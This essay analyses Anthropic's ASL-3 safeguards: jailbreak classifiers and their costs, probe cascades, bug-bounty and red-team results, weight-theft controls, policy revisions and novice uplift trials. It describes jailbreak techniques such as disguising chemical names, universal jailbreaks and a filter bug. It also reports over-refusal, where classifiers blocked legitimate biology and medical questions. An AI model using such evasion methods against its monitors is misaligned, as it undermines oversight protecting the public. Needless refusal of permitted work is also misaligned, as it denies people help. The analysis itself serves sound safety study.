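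- Rapid retraining closes holes after somebody finds them. A language model writes many variations on the new jailbreak, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them. It expected this often to take 1 to 10 days, but said that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix.
- Exemptions let some customers with a legitimate need use the model without the live classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic first checks that the organization is genuine, that its security is adequate and that it has followed the usage rules. It keeps monitoring these customers and can turn the classifiers back on.

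Anthropic tested the retraining method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split in half by date. When it trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, the share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. But false positives rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on one set of advanced biology questions. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because both halves came from the same red-teaming program, and a determined attacker might try something quite different.

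Even with all these layers, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At that rate, a jailbreak would be available for at most 9 to 18 days of a 90-day weapons project. Anthropic assumes that someone building a weapon needs steady advice, so this intermittent access would be of limited use. It would be much more useful to someone who could get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without the model. Anthropic considered this less likely, but said it had no confident view of how likely and could be less sure of its protections in that case.

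### Protections against theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it on other computers without Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring. The ASL-3 Security Standard therefore requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

"Most attackers" covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that handle the weights, and state hackers who use known techniques against many targets at once. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with the resources of a state, and employees who have or can request access to those systems. Anthropic excluded the state programs and the state-level groups because it thought a model at this threshold would add little to the harm they could already do. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic had made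 the more ambitious promise that even states would be unable to steal ASL-3 weights "without significant expense".

Anthropic planned for six methods an attacker might use to steal its model weights. An intruder could get in through an employee's device, a compromised supplier, a break-in at the office or a weakness in the company's cloud systems. Once inside, the intruder could turn limited access into wider access and send the weights out of the company. Anthropic added more than 100 controls against these methods. Many are standard at security-conscious companies, but a limit on outbound bandwidth is more unusual.

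The limit on outbound bandwidth relies on the weights being large. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, an intruder could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With outbound traffic limited to 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice the traffic and cut it off. This works even if the intruder has already taken over much of the network. The control was preliminary in May 2025. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until copying the weights unnoticed became very difficult, so the limits at launch were presumably not yet that strict. Setting them up had already required the company to work out how data was leaving its systems.

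Under two-party authorization, employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval when they request it. The permission expires automatically. A thief who tricked one employee into revealing a password would still need the key and would have to fool or recruit a second person.

Staff computers run only software on an approved list. This blocks less sophisticated malware when an employee opens a malicious file, which is how many intrusions begin. Anthropic also requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for changes to its most sensitive code, which makes it harder for an intruder to weaken the other defenses from inside.

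Audits find controls that don't work as planned. Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's initial design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, and the company hires experts to simulate attacks. But the standard requires only plans for auditing the security program, so Anthropic could meet it before anyone had audited the finished system. Anthropic's remaining tasks in May 2025 included reducing exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them.

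At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had said the standard would require. Their salaries are a continuing expense, but Anthropic would have good reason to protect its model weights even without a safety policy, because they are among its most valuable commercial assets. The security half of ASL-3 is therefore weaker evidence against the race-to-the-bottom thesis than the classifiers, which mainly protect people outside Anthropic's customer base and sometimes inconvenience customers.

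### The narrower security standard

On May 14, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The only change it listed was to a footnote about which insiders ASL-3 security did not have to protect against. The new footnote excluded a much larger group than version 2.1 had in March.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic must control | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk", from people without access to systems that process the weights |
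| Insiders it may leave out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Anyone a state has compromised, and anyone who has or can request access to those systems |

The new footnote defines the second group, which it calls "sophisticated", by their access, not their skill. An ordinary engineer qualifies if they can request an hour of access to the relevant machines. Anthropic described the number of employees who might be capable of theft as "relatively small" but gave no figure.

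Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that a jailbreak would spread a dangerous model further than theft by an employee would. This is plausible if the thief keeps the copy, but a thief could also publish it. Anthropic's safeguards report describes a scenario where an attacker steals the weights and makes a version without safeguards widely available. The company considered this unlikely, partly because it thought it would find out and shut the copy down. Its confidence in a shutdown seems optimistic, since a file that has spread across the internet is very hard to remove.

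The exclusion may also leave Anthropic less prepared for outside attackers. Criminal groups remain covered, but they often get in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them the access a dishonest employee would have. Two-party authorization reduces this problem because it applies to anyone who wants access to the weights, regardless of what the footnote requires.

The timing made critics suspect that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old, stricter one. If the company had concluded before May 14 that it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold, the stricter standard applied until that day. Anthropic may have met that standard or used stopgaps until the revision, but its public explanation covers only why the stricter standard was unnecessary, not whether the company had met it.

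The footnote later caused a second dispute. Claude also runs in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that corporate spies at these companies could access the machines with an executive's approval, and that Anthropic had promised protection against them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment. Karnofsky replied that the May 14 revision put this scenario out of scope, since he took "insiders" to include people at partner companies.

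Habryka replied that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights, but he admitted that he had asked around and still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded as it was. Habryka put the chance of such an attempt within a year at only about 6 percent. The more serious problem is that outsiders had little hope of judging whether Anthropic met the standard if a senior employee was unsure what it meant.

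### The promise to define ASL-4 first

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Before training an ASL-3 model, it would specify the dangerous capabilities at the next level and the tests that would give early warning of them, so that it would know how to recognize the next threshold before passing the current one.

Anthropic had done part of this when it released Opus 4. Its policy contained a higher CBRN threshold, for a model that could bring a team with the skills of new PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons program. But the policy did not include the warning tests, and Anthropic said only that it planned to add information about the ASL-4 protections later.

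Anthropic had dropped the commitment in version 2.1, less than two months before the release, so it did not break the policy then in force. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. This is reasonable, since a model could become dangerous in AI research well before it does in biology. The loss to safety was probably small, because Anthropic still had a written threshold to compare Opus 4 with and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4.

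The way Anthropic disclosed the change is harder to defend. The company said in the changelog at the back of the policy that it was giving up the commitment. In its online version history, however, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced.

### Later models and the end of the levels

Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections on its later top models, Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, and extended them to the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5. It released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2.

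In February 2026, Anthropic stopped organizing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around safety levels. In version 3.0 (2026), the company explained that it could not say in much detail, so far in advance, which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which protections would be enough. It now asks developers to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold.

ASL-3 remains the minimum for models that can help people make known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's classifiers must be at least as robust as its first ones, and it must continue its vetting of exempt users, bug bounties and threat intelligence. The policy is vaguer about theft, committing Anthropic only to "a number of noteworthy security controls" that will not get weaker. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against opportunistic theft, a standard close to the old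 ASL-2. It recommends much stronger security, roughly one step below RAND's highest level, for models that can help expert teams create new kinds of weapons or that can automate AI research.

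## How biological misuse classifiers work and what they cost

The live classifiers have the most easily measured running cost of all the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules used to train them. Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, is a separate document. Anthropic published the method as research in early 2025, applied a version of it to Claude Opus 4 that May, and described a much cheaper design in January 2026.

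### From written rules to a working filter

The rules are written in ordinary English. Anthropic sorted uses of Opus 4 into prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and borderline uses that could be legitimate but would also be useful to someone making a weapon. The borderline group is the hardest to handle because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask how to grow a virus.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes a simpler set of rules for chemical weapons, with only a prohibited list and a permitted list. The prohibited list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the checks on buying them. The permitted list is far longer and includes high-school lab procedures, the chemistry of baking, and making a sandwich. It also includes hacking into a power grid and running a Ponzi scheme, presumably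 because this filter screens only for chemical weapons and leaves other crimes to other safeguards. Without a long list of permitted topics, a classifier could easily learn to flag all chemistry.

A language model then writes training examples for every category. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse, to write questions and both harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals. Software turns each example into many more by translating it, paraphrasing it or disguising it with known jailbreaks, and a model also invents new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless conversations collected from outside contractors. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and run the process again without first collecting thousands of real requests for weapons.

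The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trains further on these examples. In the 2025 design, an input classifier checked the request, and an output classifier checked the answer as the main model wrote it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and if the estimate passed a set threshold, the answer stopped there. Users could therefore see the first words without waiting for a check of the full text.

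The output classifier is hard to train because it must make a prediction at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole answer. A harmful answer may also begin the same way as a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues started by comparing the classifier's estimate of harm at every token with the label for the whole answer. As training went on, they gradually switched to comparing the label with the highest estimate so far. This is closer to how the classifier is used, since one high estimate is enough to end an answer. In their test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the text a user would have seen before the cutoff was already harmful in 1.17 percent of cases.

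A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions, such as homework questions. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives.

### What the 2025 versions cost

The first prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted uses, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. With the same broad CBRN rules, the improved version refused about 1.74 percent. The best-known figure, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, comes from a version that screened only for chemical weapons. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and another sample could easily have given 0.25 or 0.5 percentage points.

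The chemical-weapons version also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. This figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's price list, though people usually describe it as extra computing power. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an average exchange cost 6.7 cents. Both classifiers were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost $0.80 per million input tokens. Having them read the request and the answer added 1.6 cents, or just under 24 percent.

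Almost all of that 1.6 cents pays for reading the input a second time. The overhead therefore depends mainly on the classifier's cost relative to the model it guards, so the same classifiers would add a much smaller percentage to the cost of a larger model.

The production classifiers on Opus 4 screened only for biological weapons. According to the safeguards report Anthropic published at launch, they were smaller than the classifiers in its earlier public red-teaming challenge and had a lower target for false positives. The company called their overhead "moderate" and gave no number. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, that the classifiers made up close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models and cut into Anthropic's profit margins.

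### The cheaper design of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the old design, whose output classifier read answers without the questions. An attacker could tell the model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents. The paper replaces the two old classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that produced it. The exchange classifier was harder to fool, but it used 50 percent more compute than the old pair because a larger model had to check the output.

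To reduce computation, the developers used a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that requires more computation. The first classifier doesn't refuse requests by itself, so it can raise many false alarms without disrupting users.

In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, every one of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* that it has learned, and adds up the results with a constant *b*:

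score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

A high score means that the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. The guarded model has already computed these activations, so no second model has to read the conversation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the sum takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a separate classifier that is small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion. The year before, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the guarded model.

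Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. Cunningham and Wei's team averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger it. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. If a harmful and a harmless answer share a harmless opening, a probe with ordinary training would learn to score that opening as 50 percent likely to be harmful, since half of its examples turn harmful. With the new weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise the score only when the harmful part begins.

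If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is weighted 55 percent to the probe and 45 percent to the classifier. In tests, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting December 1, 2025. In this shadow deployment, the system scored exchanges without interfering with them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The larger classifier therefore cleared more than 99 percent of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

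### The expected cost of a cascade

Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the cheap stage on one exchange, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive stage, and *f* the fraction of exchanges that the cheap stage passes on. Every exchange incurs the first cost and only some incur the second, so the expected cost per exchange is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Before adding the probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two ordinary classifiers. The cheaper one cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. If the expensive classifier's cost, *c*₂, is 1, the total cost is *C* = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheaper stage accounts for 77 percent of the total, as the paper also reports. Passing on fewer exchanges would have saved little more, because the cheaper stage alone costs 0.33.

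The probe nearly eliminates *c*₁. With a flag rate of 5.5 percent, *C* = 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, so the cascade is about 18 times cheaper than running the expensive classifier on everything. Newer models and better engineering also made the expensive classifier itself about three times cheaper. Together these savings should come to a factor of about 55, but the paper's figures give 43. The formula assumes that all exchanges cost the same to check, but suspicious ones may be longer than average, which would explain some of the difference.

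### Forty times cheaper than what?

The paper compares four systems, setting the compute cost of the old design at 100.

| System | Compute cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two ordinary classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

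The claim that the new system is 40 times cheaper is based on a comparison with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four, which the same researchers had just built (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43). The new system is about 29 times cheaper than the old design, which is a fairer measure of how far costs fell between generations.

Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent more compute is relative to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. It is compatible with the other claim, which compares the new classifiers with the old ones. If the old design added 23.7 percent, then 3.5 percent of that is 0.8 percent, which is close to Anthropic's figure. The match is only rough, since the 23.7 percent applied to a guarded model that took less compute to run. Amodei's 5 percent appeared in the same month as the new paper and probably describes the older classifiers then in service.

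Anthropic also announced that refusals had fallen by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. That figure compares the 2025 research version, which screened for chemical weapons, with a production system that guards a different model under different rules. The old design refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, so a more useful comparison puts the fall at about a third. The probe slightly increased refusals compared with the cascade of two ordinary classifiers. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, gives 0.036 percent refusals and a 5.4-fold saving, both of which are for the cascade without the probe.

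### Harmless exchanges blocked for each dangerous one

Even if classifiers block only 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges, most of their blocks can be mistakes, because genuine attempts to make a biological weapon are far rarer than ordinary questions. If one exchange in a million were dangerous, the classifiers would block about 500 harmless exchanges per million (0.0005 × 999,999). Even if they also caught the dangerous one, 500 of their 501 blocks would be mistakes. If they caught only half of dangerous exchanges, they would block about 1,000 harmless ones for each dangerous one they stopped.

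The 2025 chemical-weapons version would block 3,800 of every million harmless exchanges, the improved CBRN version 17,400, and the prototype 440,000.

The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, and the ratio depends heavily on it. If one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifiers would block only five harmless exchanges for each dangerous one. There is little public data for estimating the actual rate. According to Common Dreams, a September 2026 Anthropic report described five cases of biological misuse over eight months, but each case may have involved many exchanges, and there may have been other cases. The 0.05 percent also includes correct blocks, so the true false-positive rate is slightly lower.

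Anthropic can't reasonably treat a single flag as evidence against a user, because nearly all of the people whose exchanges the classifiers block are innocent. Blocking one answer burdens them much less than a ban would, since most can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The benefit of each correct block is also smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic expects an amateur to need dozens of answers to make a weapon.

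The average false positive rate also doesn't show which users are blocked. For most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds that allowed the classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This controls how often the classifiers interrupt people with everyday questions, but does little to limit how often they interrupt biologists. If one exchange in 1,000 were about advanced biology and all the false positives fell there, a system with an overall false positive rate of 0.05 percent would block half of those exchanges.

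The evidence suggests that false positives do concentrate in this way. When Anthropic tested the classifiers it was about to put on Opus 4, they blocked either the question or the model's answer for 72.3 percent of the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out some of the clearly hazardous material. Anthropic presented the result as evidence of good coverage, which it is, but a virologist without an exemption would have found the model close to useless for such questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests even more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

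### Costs that the compute figures leave out

The classifiers also create work for customers. In its help pages for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic warned that long, complicated instructions and strings of code such as git commit hashes, which programmers use to identify versions of their work, could trigger the filters. Both resemble tricks that attackers use to hide a request. Anthropic advised developers to keep their prompts simple and explain any encoded text. It also recommended that they write software to detect a block, retry automatically with the older Sonnet 4, and log false positives. The 23.7 percent and 1 percent figures don't include the time this takes from people who have nothing to do with biology.

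A fallback passes a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which annoys users less but still annoys them. Anthropic has sometimes set its filters far too broadly. In August 2026 it changed the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The fallbacks had affected users asking about their lab results or symptoms, among others.

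Staff time is probably the largest expense in developing the classifiers. The 2025 paper has 43 authors and the 2026 paper has 29, with many names on both. Not all of them worked on the project full time, but they included people who trained the classifiers, built the software that delivers them, or built the monitoring. Frontier labs were competing fiercely for such people, who could otherwise have been improving the product. Outside testing was cheap by comparison. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty program for an estimated 4,700 hours of attacks, or about $20 an hour. It later raised the maximum reward for a single universal jailbreak to $35,000.

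After launch, staff also spend time vetting exempt customers and retraining the classifiers. The software around a classifier needs as much care as the classifier itself. During the first bounty program, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant's apparently universal jailbreak depended on this error.

Unfinished classifiers can also delay a release. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a few days before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that the model might help people create biological weapons unless it had the right safeguards. Anthropic released the model that month under ASL-2. A few weeks of delay could easily cost a company in a close race more than running the classifiers for a year.

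### What cheaper classifiers reveal about commitment

The cost of running classifiers, which CSET calls an installment cost, has become small. A lab that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay about $237 million extra at the rate of the 2025 research version, and about $10 million at an overhead of 1 percent. A company with no real concern for safety might pay $10 million a year just to avoid bad publicity. So a lab's continued use of classifiers in late 2026 is weaker evidence of its intentions than it was in 2025.

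Anthropic's original decision to put the classifiers on Opus 4 is better evidence. No rival had forced it to act, and it had measured a substantial overhead in research, with no guarantee that this would fall so far. But the production version was already smaller and narrower than the research version, so the 23.7 percent overhead measured in research overstates what Anthropic gave up.

The spending on research to make classifiers cheaper is also some evidence of commitment, because it resembles one of CSET's reducible costs. It saves money only if a company keeps running the classifiers, and a company that planned to remove them soon would have saved more by waiting. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a company that expected governments or large customers to demand classifiers would make the same investment.

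The fall in cost is good for safety even though it weakens the signal. Amodei worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove their classifiers to save money and each removal puts pressure on the rest. He notes that only some other companies have classifiers and that nothing requires them to keep them. A company could undercut its rivals' prices noticeably by dropping classifiers at a cost of 24 percent, but would gain almost nothing at 1 percent. Anthropic also made the lower figure easier for competitors to reach by publishing the method, apart from some details it withheld for security, although each competitor must still train a probe on its own model.

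Refusals of legitimate requests are now a bigger drawback than computing costs. Better engineering has made the computing nearly free, but legitimate biology still overlaps with weapons work, and a blocked researcher can switch to a competitor within minutes. Anyone with an account can also observe refusals, while only Anthropic can measure its computing costs. If competition starts to weaken these safeguards, higher thresholds and narrower rules are therefore more likely than a decision to switch the classifiers off. Refusals would also fall if the classifiers became more accurate, so outsiders would need to know whether they still stop the same attacks to tell which change had occurred.

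## How well the classifiers stop misuse

There is good evidence on whether classifiers block known attacks, reasonable evidence on whether they make new attacks harder to find, and very little on whether they lower the chance that somebody builds and uses a biological weapon. Each question needs its own evidence, because classifiers might stop every attack their developers know about and still fail against a new one. They might also make new attacks very hard to find without making a biological attack less likely, if the people able to carry one out don't need the model.

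### Blocking known attacks

In early 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks of the time and others designed to get around classifiers. The share of prompts that succeeded was 86 percent without classifiers and 4.4 percent with them.

This is a large drop, but the test was fairly easy for the classifiers. Anthropic had also trained them on machine-written attacks, and the test used a fixed list of prompts, whereas a person would change tactics after failing.

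The average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If an amateur needed 50 answers and each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of succeeding, they would need about 1,140 attempts, compared with 58 on the unprotected model. Anthropic would then have more than a thousand blocked requests that it could notice. But if most of the successes came from one technique, someone who found it might get all 50 answers almost at once. For this reason, Anthropic's red-teaming concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

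Cunningham and colleagues tested the linear probe in the 2026 design on more realistic attacks, using about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers. The best probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. The researchers also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had come out, so the true miss rate may be higher.

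### Finding new attacks

For its first bug bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and Anthropic concluded that none had succeeded. But they were attacking the early prototype, which refused so many ordinary requests that few customers would have accepted it.

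In a public challenge in February 2025, participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge.

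The challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues then ran similar programs against four systems, using eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and as a universal jailbreak if it got such answers to all eight.

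| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cascade of two ordinary classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The cascade with a probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities and, if attempts are independent, there would have been about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the cascade of two ordinary classifiers, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one is no evidence that the probe made the system more robust. The results suggest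 that Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers without making them obviously weaker.

Some attackers are stronger than the bounty hunters. Experts outside the program, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two ordinary classifiers, but the bounty hunters found none.

Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less useful. Many force the model to read and write in a disguised form, which interferes with solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 percent right. Under one jailbreak it got 49 percent, and under another 32.3 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. An amateur who couldn't tell good answers from bad would struggle to use such a model. But the researchers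 expected attackers to find jailbreaks that reduced performance less.

The best measurement from outside the companies comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across biological questions. Jailbreaking the later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

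This is impressive progress for six months, though the comparison covers only two unnamed models and the starting point was very low. Seven hours is one working day for a professional. The institute thought a novice would need far longer, but a novice could also use a jailbreak published by somebody skilled. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards, so jailbreaking does not always make a model much less capable.

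The institute also found that protection was very uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and defenses were usually weaker outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In a public competition covering many kinds of harmful request, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their robustness. The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. If so, a company can save money on safeguards and release a more capable model with weaker protection.

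The unevenness remained the following summer. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that researchers at the networking company Cisco had obtained biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88 percent. Extracting some information is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, but a determined novice can start with whichever chatbot is least resistant.

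### How much models help novices

Blocking a model's answers prevents misuse by amateurs only if those answers would have helped them. Models clearly help with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered questions and completed computer-based tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model.

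Building a weapon also takes laboratory work, and help from AI models has been much harder to detect there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked through tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type that does not cause disease. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of the help the classifiers were meant to prevent.

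Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't show that the models gave no help. Pooling all the tasks afterward, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The results best fit a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely for the models and novices of 2025.

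Anthropic had found a bigger effect on planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's trials alongside others. An eight-person laboratory trial found no evidence of help, but in a planning trial people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 partly because of evidence like the planning result. The laboratory trial suggests that, in 2025, better plans did not lead to much more success in the lab.

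The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND went through the participants' chats and notebooks and found another cause, which they report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026).

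In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the materials they requested included the right fragments. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

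Much of the failure therefore came before manual skill mattered, often because a model had given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. The 41 percent figure may be too optimistic, since people who caught the model's errors were probably better at the rest of the task as well. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about current models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing from their team's laboratory experience that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

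The trial ended in August 2025, its results came out in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed that November. By then the companies had replaced every model used in the trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* sensibly concludes that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect. Even if classifiers from 2025 prevented little harm at the time, they may have been worth building, because Anthropic had a working system before its models became more useful in a laboratory.

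### What Anthropic found among its users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, offers a rare look at real use. It describes five cases in the eight months to August in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All five involved working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and did not assert that any of them intended harm. The headline of Engadget's article, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes well beyond this, but the article quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

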